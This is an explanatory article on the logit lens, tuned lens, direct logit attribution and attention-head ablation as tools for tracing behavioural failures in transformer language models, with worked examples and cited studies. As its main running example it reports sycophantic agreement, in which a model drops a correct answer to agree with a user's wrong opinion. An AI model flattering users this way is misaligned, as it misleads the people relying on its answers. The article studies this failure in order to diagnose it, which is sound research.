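# Logit lens and attention-head ablation as tools for locating the causes of behavioural failures in transformer language models

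## Transformers, prediction scores and the search for a cause

The logit lens and attention-head ablation are methods for examining the inside of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. The logit lens converts the numbers a model holds partway through its computation into a prediction of the next word, which shows at what depth an answer becomes readable. Attention-head ablation removes the contribution of one or more attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another, and measures how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers use them to look for the causes of failures such as repeating a falsehood from the prompt or complying with a request that the model should refuse.

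Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, give a simple example of such a failure. They put four-choice science questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with about eight billion parameters. To one question the model answers (D), helium, which is correct. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model answers (B), hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement, and it is common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, stated a wrong opinion to seven models of similar size and found that they agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. (The rate covers every question, including those that a model would have got wrong anyway.)

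The model's parameters are the same in both runs. Only the prompt differs, which changes the intermediate values the model computes. The aim is to find which of those changes produced the wrong answer.

### Why the output text cannot settle the matter

A model can give the same wrong answer for at least two reasons. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to use it under a particular prompt.

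Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They drew six answers to each trivia question, counted the fact as missing if none was right and as known if all six were, and set aside the rest. When they then changed the prompt, the models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the new prompt. Some errors appeared even under a "truthful" prompt, which asked for factual and precise answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the ordinary prompt but named the Arctic fox under the "truthful" one.

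The distinction matters for repair because an added instruction to answer factually, whatever problems the text contained, corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts but at most 3.2% of the errors where the fact was missing.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning.

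So several well-chosen prompts can distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge without examining the model's internals, though a single wrong answer cannot. The prompts do not reveal the computation that kept the model from using what it knew. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways. In the helium example, the model plainly has the fact, since it answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. The remaining task is to find where the opinion enters the computation and what effect it has there.

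### One prediction, step by step

A decoder-only transformer reads a text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Chen and colleagues end each prompt with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". The next token is then the answer letter, so the whole failure occurs in one prediction at one position.

The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. This step is called embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The running vector at a position is called its residual stream. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is roughly the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, this vector holds 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, depicts the result as a grid of states, with a column for each token.

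Each layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of attention heads as moving information between positions. A head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position it can attend to. It then averages these vectors, weighting each by how well its position matches the current one, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the residual stream.

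The course page uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model continues with "trumpet". The vector at the last position starts out as the embedding of "the", which contains no information about instruments, so attention heads have to bring that information over from the earlier words. Similarly, the user's opinion, the letter (B), appears earlier in the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so the opinion must reach the final position through one or more heads. This makes heads an obvious place to look, but many heads may be responsible, and they may differ from question to question.

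After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector at the last position. The unembedding matrix then turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

### The residual stream as a sum

Leaving out the normalisation steps, the update at one position is:

h_l = h_(l-1) + attention_l + MLP_l

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, attention_l is the combined output of that layer's heads, and MLP_l is the output of its MLP layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Applying the equation repeatedly, from the last layer back to the first, shows that the final vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. The attention term is itself a sum over heads. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual implementation, in which one large matrix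 combines all the heads, is mathematically the same as each head adding its own output independently.

Both methods rely on this sum. The vector after layer 10 is a partial version of the final vector and has the same length, so an experimenter using the logit lens can apply the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to it directly and read off a prediction. Ablation is possible because each head contributes a separate term, which an experimenter can delete or replace without changing the other heads in the layer.

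The sum can also give too simple a picture. Each layer computes its output from the stream it receives, so removing a head in layer 12 also changes what every later layer computes. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase earlier information from the stream by writing its negative, so a prediction that is readable in a middle layer may be gone by the last. Omitting the normalisation is a smaller problem. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear adjustment with one overall rescaling.

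### Logits and logit differences

The score that a model gives a token before softmax is the token's logit. If z_t is the logit of token t, softmax gives the probability

p_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

The useful quantity for comparing two answers is usually the logit difference, which is the score of one minus the score of the other. For the helium question, it is Δ = z_D − z_B. The softmax denominator is the same for both answers, so the probability of D divided by the probability of B is exp(Δ).

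Suppose that without the opinion Δ is 2. Then (D) is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as (B). If we count only these two answers, (D) has 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, of the probability. If the opinion lowers Δ to −1, the share of (D) falls to 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%, and hydrogen, answer (B), becomes more likely. The actual probabilities of both answers are lower than these shares because other tokens also have some probability. Chen and colleagues apply softmax to the four answer letters alone, so each letter gets 25% when the state favours none of them.

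Logit differences have practical advantages over probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves Δ unchanged, so Δ reflects only the difference between the two answers. Δ can also still change substantially when probabilities barely do. For example, a rise in Δ from 6 to 8 lifts the two-way share only from 99.8% to 99.97%. If the final rescaling is held constant, Δ is also the sum of separate contributions from each term in the residual stream, whereas a probability can't be split up this way.

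The logit difference, Δ, can make an intervention look more effective than it is. If ablation damages a model so badly that it no longer distinguishes between the answers, Δ moves from −1 to 0, which looks like progress towards the correct answer. Accuracy is therefore worth checking too.

### Contrast pairs

The prompts with and without the opinion form a contrast pair, meaning two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, only one of which produces the failure. Comparing them narrows the search for the cause, because anything identical in the two runs cannot explain why the answers differ.

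To build good pairs, Chen and colleagues started from 2,476 questions and kept those that the model answered correctly alone but got wrong after an incorrect opinion. They also swapped letters and answer texts, and dropped any question where the model failed to follow the correct text to its new letter, because its answer might have come from a memorised letter. For each remaining question, they used the wrong option that shifted the model most. That gives a strong signal to trace, but the pairs show the failure near its worst and don't show how often it happens.

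Even with a clean pair of prompts, a head could behave differently either because one prompt contains an opinion or because the model is about to produce (B) instead of (D). To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues add a control prompt with no opinion in which helium has the label (B). The model again switches from (D) to (B), this time correctly. Heads that matter for both switches probably help select or output the answer, while heads that matter only when the user has stated an opinion are better candidates for carrying that opinion.

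### Four claims about a cause

Suppose an experimenter finds a head that seems to be involved in the helium error. Four claims about it are easy to run together:

- Information about the wrong answer can be decoded from the activations at that place.
- The head affects the output, so that removing it changes the logit difference.
- The head does a specific job in the failure, such as carrying the user's opinion to the final position.
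- Changing the head repairs the failure without other damage.

The logit lens tests decodability, but only for information that already lines up with the model's output vocabulary. Chen and colleagues stress that it misses signals in any other form. It also cannot show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though the classifier could recover little about the count. In language models too, decodable information can have no effect on the output. No attention head remains after the last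 layer to move information between positions, so anything decoded there at an earlier position has no influence on the next token predicted at the final position.

Ablating a head is a much better test of whether it affects the output than looking at where it attends. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers once read attention weights as explanations, until experiments showed that very different weights could yield the same predictions. Evidence from interventions also has limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If changing activations at a layer changes how often a model refuses, that supports a claim about the effect of this change on the prompts tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal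 mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attacks.

Neither method alone establishes what a head does. If agreement with the user drops after ablation, the head may have carried information about the user's opinion, but it may also have written out whichever letter the model had selected, or supported question answering in general. Distinguishing these explanations requires controls such as the relabelled prompt.

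The logit lens can at most suggest where to try a repair. Ablation can test one, provided the experimenter also measures what else changed. Barez and colleagues caution that changing even a causally validated mechanism may not reliably control the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that researchers can decode information from a model's activations without being able to repair its behaviour. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient cases, and it flagged 65 of the 144 that involved a hazard. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations did far better. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, it ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. That figure probably overstates what the model represents about danger. A single physician wrote 132 of the hazardous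 cases, and the other 12 came from real patient messages, most of which were harmless. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 83% on the same measure.

Basu and colleagues then used the logit lens to choose a layer and added to its activations a correction pointing from the missed hazards towards the detected ones. At moderate strength, this fixed 6 of the 79 misses but undid 6 of the 65 correct detections. A much stronger intervention at the next layer, which they chose with the classifier, fixed 19 misses and undid 4 correct detections. Neither intervention removed attention heads, so the results don't show whether ablation would have done better.

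## How the logit lens reads layers and individual heads

The logit lens applies a transformer's last step, the final normalisation and unembedding, to the vector that leaves every layer, so a model with 28 layers gives 28 predictions for the same token instead of one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a token position, usually the last one in the prompt. Run the model once and save the residual stream at that position after each layer.
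2. Take the saved vector h_l for one layer l and apply the model's own final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax to get probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer.

As a formula:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The method reuses parts that the model already has, so it needs no training, and a single run supplies all the vectors.

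At the last layer, the formula is the model's ordinary output step, so the lens must reproduce the real prediction there. Rana (2026) used this as a check on every prompt in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why a model uses a word that the prompt forbids. The first version of the study had applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and Rana reran all the experiments after correcting this and several other errors.

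Researchers usually display the results as a heatmap, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. *PatchLens* (2026) describes each cell as showing the most probable token and one number, such as its probability or rank.

### The first results, in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

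On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the logit lens predictions improved gradually with depth. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right grammatical type, and by the middle of the network the prediction was often close to the final one. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top prediction in some layers was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". The final prediction wasn't always correct. After "model with 175", the top prediction was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the last layer, but the text continued with "billion".

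The input tokens were almost never the top prediction, even after the first layer. This was unexpected, because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the input token, and GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Some trace of the input did remain, and rare words in particular kept a fairly high rank for many layers.

One test prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached a high rank only in the last layers. An attention head may have brought it to the final position late, or it may have been there earlier in a form that the lens could not read. The word's rank across layers alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which matters for any failure in which a model copies something from its prompt.

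Nothing guarantees that intermediate vectors are readable at all. A model could rotate its vectors in a different way at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and produce exactly the same output, and the lens would then show only noise. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not work like this:

- Each layer adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep information in the same directions from one layer to the next.
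- Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. Ten weights of 0.1 cost a tenth as much as a single weight of 1, so the penalty favours many small changes over one large one.

These reasons make a gradual change plausible, but nostalgebraist acknowledged that they don't explain why the input disappears so abruptly. They also don't rule out representational drift, in which the directions that encode the same information change from layer to layer. One response to drift is the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer.

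Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to measure how often later layers change early predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. Later layers overturned about 80% of the first layer's predictions of these frequent tokens and almost all of its predictions of rarer ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that a frequent word is the best guess when little information about the context is available. A token's early lead is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles a particular question.

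### What the curves measure

The simplest quantity to plot is the top token at each layer, but this leaves out lower-ranked tokens. Plotting the rank of a chosen token shows how its position changes across layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The natural continuation, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer, so a plot of top tokens would miss its earlier rise.

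Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all tokens)

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens share it equally and 0.37 if they split it 88 to 12. When entropy falls, the prediction has become more concentrated, possibly on a wrong answer.

If the possible answers are known, an experimenter can apply softmax to their logits alone, as Chen and colleagues did with the four answer letters. This makes the answers easy to compare but can exaggerate a trivial lead. Suppose that at some layer (D) has a probability of 0.02% in the full vocabulary and (B) has 0.01%. A softmax over just these two letters gives (D) 67%, even though neither ranks near the top of the vocabulary. Plotting each letter's rank in the full vocabulary as well shows when this happens.

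#### When an answer settles

The saturation layer is the layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from Geva and colleagues (2022). In one example from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. On average across 60,000 tokens of news text, the leading tokens also settled in order of rank, starting with first place.

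Lioubashevski and colleagues found a similar order of saturation in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so part of the pattern must come from the architecture. The saturation layer is therefore not necessarily the layer that determines the model's prediction.

The correct answer can first become the top prediction many layers before it stays there. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) compares these two layers on questions whose answer appeared in one of several documents in the prompt. The gap between them was widest, on average, when the relevant document was in the middle. The correct answer first became the top prediction at about the same depth as when the document was elsewhere, but the prediction took many more layers to become stable, a difference that recording only the first appearance would have missed.

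A third option is to find the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *The Hard Decision Layer* by ranking the four answer letters at every layer in four models, using 100 questions from each of four datasets.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest change came at layer 18 of 32 on three of the datasets and at layer 23 on the other. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the average rank of the eventual answer improved from 2.54 to 1.52 at layer 18, where random ordering would give 2.5. The lens ranked the correct letter first for 24% of questions before that layer, 63% after it and 80% at the end, so many answers were still unsettled after layer 18. Qwen3-4B fits the idea of a single decision layer better, with lens accuracy of 26% before layer 25 of 36, 87% after it and 86% at the end.

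#### When two prompts diverge

For a contrast pair, the natural comparison is between the two prompts' curves for the same answer. The critical layer is the one after which the curves diverge. Since they rarely separate all at once, experimenters need a rule to pick it, such as the first layer where the gap exceeds a threshold and stays above it, or they can report a range of layers.

Rana gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

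Failures were concentrated among the words the model was most likely to use, so Rana compared failures and successes with similar starting probabilities. In one group, the words had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. Up to layer 21, in a model with layers numbered 0 to 27, the lens showed a probability near zero for the word in every case. Without the instruction, the probability then rose to 0.94 in the cases that would fail once the instruction was added and 0.93 in those that would succeed. With the instruction, it kept rising to 0.86 in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22.

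Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared in the answer, which partly explains the size of the final gap. The location of the split is more informative, because it suggests that the word becomes readable in both groups and that the last few layers suppress it only in the successes. The flat stretch before layer 22 is harder to interpret, because two probabilities near zero look identical on a plot even if their logits differ considerably. The groups may therefore have differed earlier, and plotting logit differences or ranks would be a better test.

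### Which token, and at which position

A lens reading covers one token at a time, but many answers are several tokens long. Rana tracked only the first token of each forbidden word. Rana then repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 prompts where the word was a single token, and the main results held.

First tokens can also be ambiguous. "New York" and "New Orleans" both begin with "New", so a lead for "New" doesn't show which one the model favours. An answer may also have several forms. Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they tracked only the standard labels, such as "B", and would have missed a preference for "b" or "second" in the intermediate layers.

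When an answer has several tokens, an experimenter can apply the logit lens at the position where the model predicts each one, with the earlier answer tokens already in the text. Gupta and colleagues did this for facts such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, where the answer is "New York City". For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. The later tokens therefore reveal little about when the model selected the answer, so the first token is usually the one to examine. Single-letter answers, as in Chen and colleagues' prompts, avoid these complications.

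Which position to read depends on what the researcher wants to know. At the last position of the prompt, the lens shows how the prediction of the answer develops across layers. At an earlier position, it shows a prediction of the token that comes next there, so the answer need not appear.

Some studies apply the lens at several positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. The models perform a multi-step calculation, and the lens measures the probability of each correct intermediate value at each reasoning position. If the values become readable one after another, the model is probably working through the steps, but if the final value is readable from the start, it has probably taken a shortcut.

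Experimenters can also take readings within a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why models miscount the letters in a word, applies the lens before each attention layer and again before the MLP layer that follows it. If the correct count loses its lead between those two readings, the attention layer caused the change. If it loses its lead between the second reading and the next layer, the MLP did. Tracing the change to an attention layer narrows the search to that layer's heads but doesn't show which of them are responsible.

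### From the whole stream to one head

Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to one component's output instead of the whole residual stream. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the logit lens identifies where an answer becomes visible, while attribution identifies which components write it into the stream.

With normalisation left out, the logit of a token y is the dot product of the final vector h_L with u_y, the row of the unembedding matrix for that token. Since h_L is the sum of the embedding h_0, the head outputs a and the MLP outputs m, the dot product splits up in the same way:

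z_y = u_y · h_0 + (sum of u_y · a over all heads) + (sum of u_y · m over all MLP layers)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. To compare two answers, an experimenter projects a component's output onto the difference between the answers' unembedding rows. For example, a head's contribution to the logit difference between (D) and (B) is (u_D − u_B) · a. Without normalisation, the change in the lens reading from one layer to the next is exactly the sum of the contributions of that layer's components.

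A small example illustrates both methods. Suppose that a model has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers. The unembedding row for Helium is (1, 0), and the row for Hydrogen is (0, 1). The stream at the last position starts at (0, 0). Head A writes (2, 0) in layer 1, head B writes (0, 3) in layer 2, and nothing else writes to the stream. Δ is the Helium logit minus the Hydrogen logit.

| Point of reading | Residual stream | Helium logit | Hydrogen logit | Δ | Probability of Helium |
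|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After layer 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |

The lens shows that Helium leads by 2 after layer 1 and that Hydrogen leads by 1 after layer 2. Attribution then divides the final Δ between the heads, with head A contributing +2 and head B contributing −3, for a total of −1. Hydrogen overtakes Helium because B adds more to the Hydrogen logit than A added to the Helium logit, not because the Helium logit falls. Attribution therefore assigns the reversal to B.

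### Why the normalisation must be held fixed

Real models normalise the final vector before unembedding it. Llama and Qwen models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, γ. The root mean square depends on all the components together, so normalising each one separately gives vectors that do not add up to the normalised final vector.

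Normalising each head's output separately can badly distort the result, as the two heads show. If all gains are 1, A's output (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and B's output (0, 3) becomes (0, 1.41). The contributions now cancel, so Hydrogen no longer leads. Its lead came from B writing a longer vector than A, and separate normalisation removes that difference in length.

The solution is to take the root mean square of the actual final vector and use that one number for every component. For a component with output c, Rana's formula is

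contribution of c to z_y = u_y · (γ × c) / rms(h_L)

where γ × c multiplies entry by entry. With the divisor fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, and the contributions add up exactly to the final logit. Rana confirmed that they did. In the example, the final vector (2, 3) has a root mean square of 2.55. Head A therefore contributes +0.78 to Δ and head B contributes −1.18, which gives the correct normalised total of −0.39 after rounding.

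The attribution is exact only for the run that supplied the divisor, so it does not predict what the logit would be without one of its parts. If B's output were absent, the root mean square would drop to 1.41, and Helium would lead by 1.41, not by the 0.78 that attribution assigns to A.

Some studies simplify further. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from a linear approximation to the final normalisation and then drops it, so a head's score is just the projection of its raw output. Ignoring the common divisor doesn't change how the heads rank within one prediction, but ignoring the gains can. The same issue arises when researchers trace how one head influences a later one, because models also normalise the stream before each attention layer. For that case, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*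 (2024) describes using either an average scale from many inputs or the exact scale from each run.

### Attribution applied to failures

Rana used attribution to find which components distinguished failures from successes, summing over all the heads in each layer. The largest difference was in the last layer. For the words the model was most inclined to use, that layer's MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention heads subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Both differences favoured the forbidden word in failures, but the MLP's was about seven times as large (2.8 against 0.4).

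A separate experiment also suggested that no single attention layer was responsible for the failures. Rana took the attention output of one layer at a time from the run without the instruction and inserted it into the run with the instruction, at the last position. This changed the forbidden word's probability by no more than 0.10 at any layer. Examining only heads would have missed most of the direct difference between failures and successes.

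In other failures, attribution points to a specific head. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, predicts the third letter of an acronym. The study first identified three heads responsible for the task. It then generated examples that the model got wrong and found that many had A or S as the correct third letter. Attribution over every head on the misclassified examples identified head 10.10 (head 10 in layer 10) as the main source of the error.

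Head 10.10 was also one of the three heads that performed the task. A head that contributes heavily to an error may therefore be a useful component that writes the wrong letter on some inputs, rather than a dedicated "error head", in which case deleting it could damage correct answers too. To see what the head was writing, the study projected head 10.10's output onto the directions of all the capital letters, not only the correct one and its rival.

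Projecting a head's output onto many tokens can suggest what the head does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Some heads lowered the logits of digits already present in a particular group of columns and raised the logits of the missing ones, as Sudoku's rules require. The study checked this interpretation by replacing a head's output with its average. Doing this to one head that covers columns 4 to 6 changed the suppression measure by 1.43 logits in the target comparison and by −0.17 in a control.

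A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be split by source token, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) then adds up the contributions from all the tokens in a span of the prompt. For the question about helium, this would show how much of a head's push towards (B) came from the user's stated opinion and how much from the list of options. However, by the middle layers the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so a contribution from the position of "(B)" may partly reflect earlier words.

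### What the direct path leaves out

Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path from a component's output through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix. It doesn't count the output's effect on later components. Suppose a head copies the user's opinion to the last position in a form unrelated to any answer letter, and a later MLP converts it into a higher logit for (B). The method attributes the whole increase to the MLP and none to the head, although the error depends on both. Rana's large MLP contributions could conceal such heads.

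Direct logit attribution can also overstate a head's effect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a head in a four-layer model whose output later components erase from the residual stream. Attribution still credits the head with promoting a token, though little of that effect remains at the end. The total remains correct because the erasing components have contributions of the opposite sign, but the head's own figure is misleading in isolation. The paper recommends averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which tends to cancel spurious contributions, and adding experiments that capture indirect effects.

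A head's direct effect on the logits can be real but still be a response to what earlier components have written. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which mostly lowers the logits of certain tokens. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and reduces that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Most of the head's effect on the model's performance travels along the direct path, so attribution measures it well. On a narrow test where the repeated word is correct, however, the head looks as if it simply promotes wrong answers.

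Head B in the example could be similar. It contributed −3 to Δ, but the calculation does not show why it wrote (0, 3). B may have copied Hydrogen from the user's opinion, or it may have responded to the lead that head A had given Helium, in which case changing A would also change B. The calculation also does not show whether B writes Hydrogen when the prompt contains no opinion, though comparing B's contribution across the two prompts of a contrast pair would help with that. Finding out whether the model would answer Helium without B requires a separate run with the head removed.

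## Where the logit lens misreads, and the lenses built to correct it

The logit lens decodes every layer with a matrix that training fitted only to the last one. The sum in the residual stream shows what this leaves out. For any layer l, the final vector is

h_L = h_l + (sum of the updates from all layers after l)

and the lens sets the second term to zero. In GPT-2 this works fairly well. In several other models the lens gives nonsense through most of the network, or it gives readable words that say little about the model's eventual prediction.

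### Drift, outlier dimensions and bias

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the logit lens on several families of open models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when modified to run the model's last layer before unembedding. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token, not a plausible next word. A researcher studying why a model repeats words from its prompt could easily mistake that artefact for the failure.

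One cause is representational drift. Suppose a middle layer stores evidence for helium along one direction, and the last few layers rotate it towards helium's row of the unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses that row at every depth, so it measures the wrong direction in the middle layers. To look for drift, Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the residual stream vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it.

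Outlier dimensions, a few entries of the vector that vary far more than the rest, at first hid this gradual drift. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, and the drift became visible only after both were removed. Outliers can also distort the lens directly, because under normalisation one very large entry shrinks all the others and their contributions to the logits.

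A further problem is bias, meaning that the lens favours some tokens over others whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum of p × log(p / q) over all tokens

Here p is the model's average distribution and q is the lens's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap between them was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times less probability than the model did, on a logarithmic average weighted by p. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005.

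A token can climb between a middle layer and the last one just because this bias makes the lens always underrate it in the middle. Contrast pairs offer some protection, because if the lens adds roughly the same error to a token's logit under both prompts, subtracting one curve from the other at the same layer cancels the error. This correction isn't possible with a single curve.

Few people still study BLOOM or GPT-Neo, but the logit lens has the same problem with newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained corrected lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the corrected lens ranked the eventual prediction first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The logit lens almost never did so until the final phase of processing,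 which took up the last 21% of layers on average across the eight models.

Rana's curves for forbidden words also came from a Qwen2.5 model, so they may be flat before layer 22 more because of the lens than because of the model's computation.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, adjusts each layer's vector before decoding it:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

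The vector b_l represents the typical sum of the later updates, which is treated as zero in the logit lens. The matrix A_l maps the directions used at layer l to those used by the unembedding matrix. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which are trained while the model's parameters stay fixed. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens.

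Training then adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at that layer. Suppose the model's final distribution gives Helium 88% and Hydrogen 12%. A lens that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.33, using natural logarithms. One that gives Helium 27% and Hydrogen 73% has a divergence of 0.82, and only an exact match scores zero. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, so training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of layers took under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

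Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, which measures how poorly a distribution predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, including those on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and much less bias. Its results also varied less between separately trained models. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a dataset of conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna.

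The choice of lens can change a conclusion about depth. Belrose and colleagues found the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer to each question stopped changing, then tested whether answers that settled in later layers were also learned later in training. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions are paraphrases, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. Because the two lenses can support opposite conclusions, researchers should specify which one they used when they report that an answer settles at a given layer.

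#### The causal test

A trained lens might predict well by using features that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in three steps:

1. Search for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most. Removal here means setting the vector's component along that direction to its average over the dataset.
2. Repeat the search for further directions, each at right angles to those already found.
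3. Remove each direction from the model's own residual stream at the same layer and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens generally had a larger effect on the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The converse held less well, since even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

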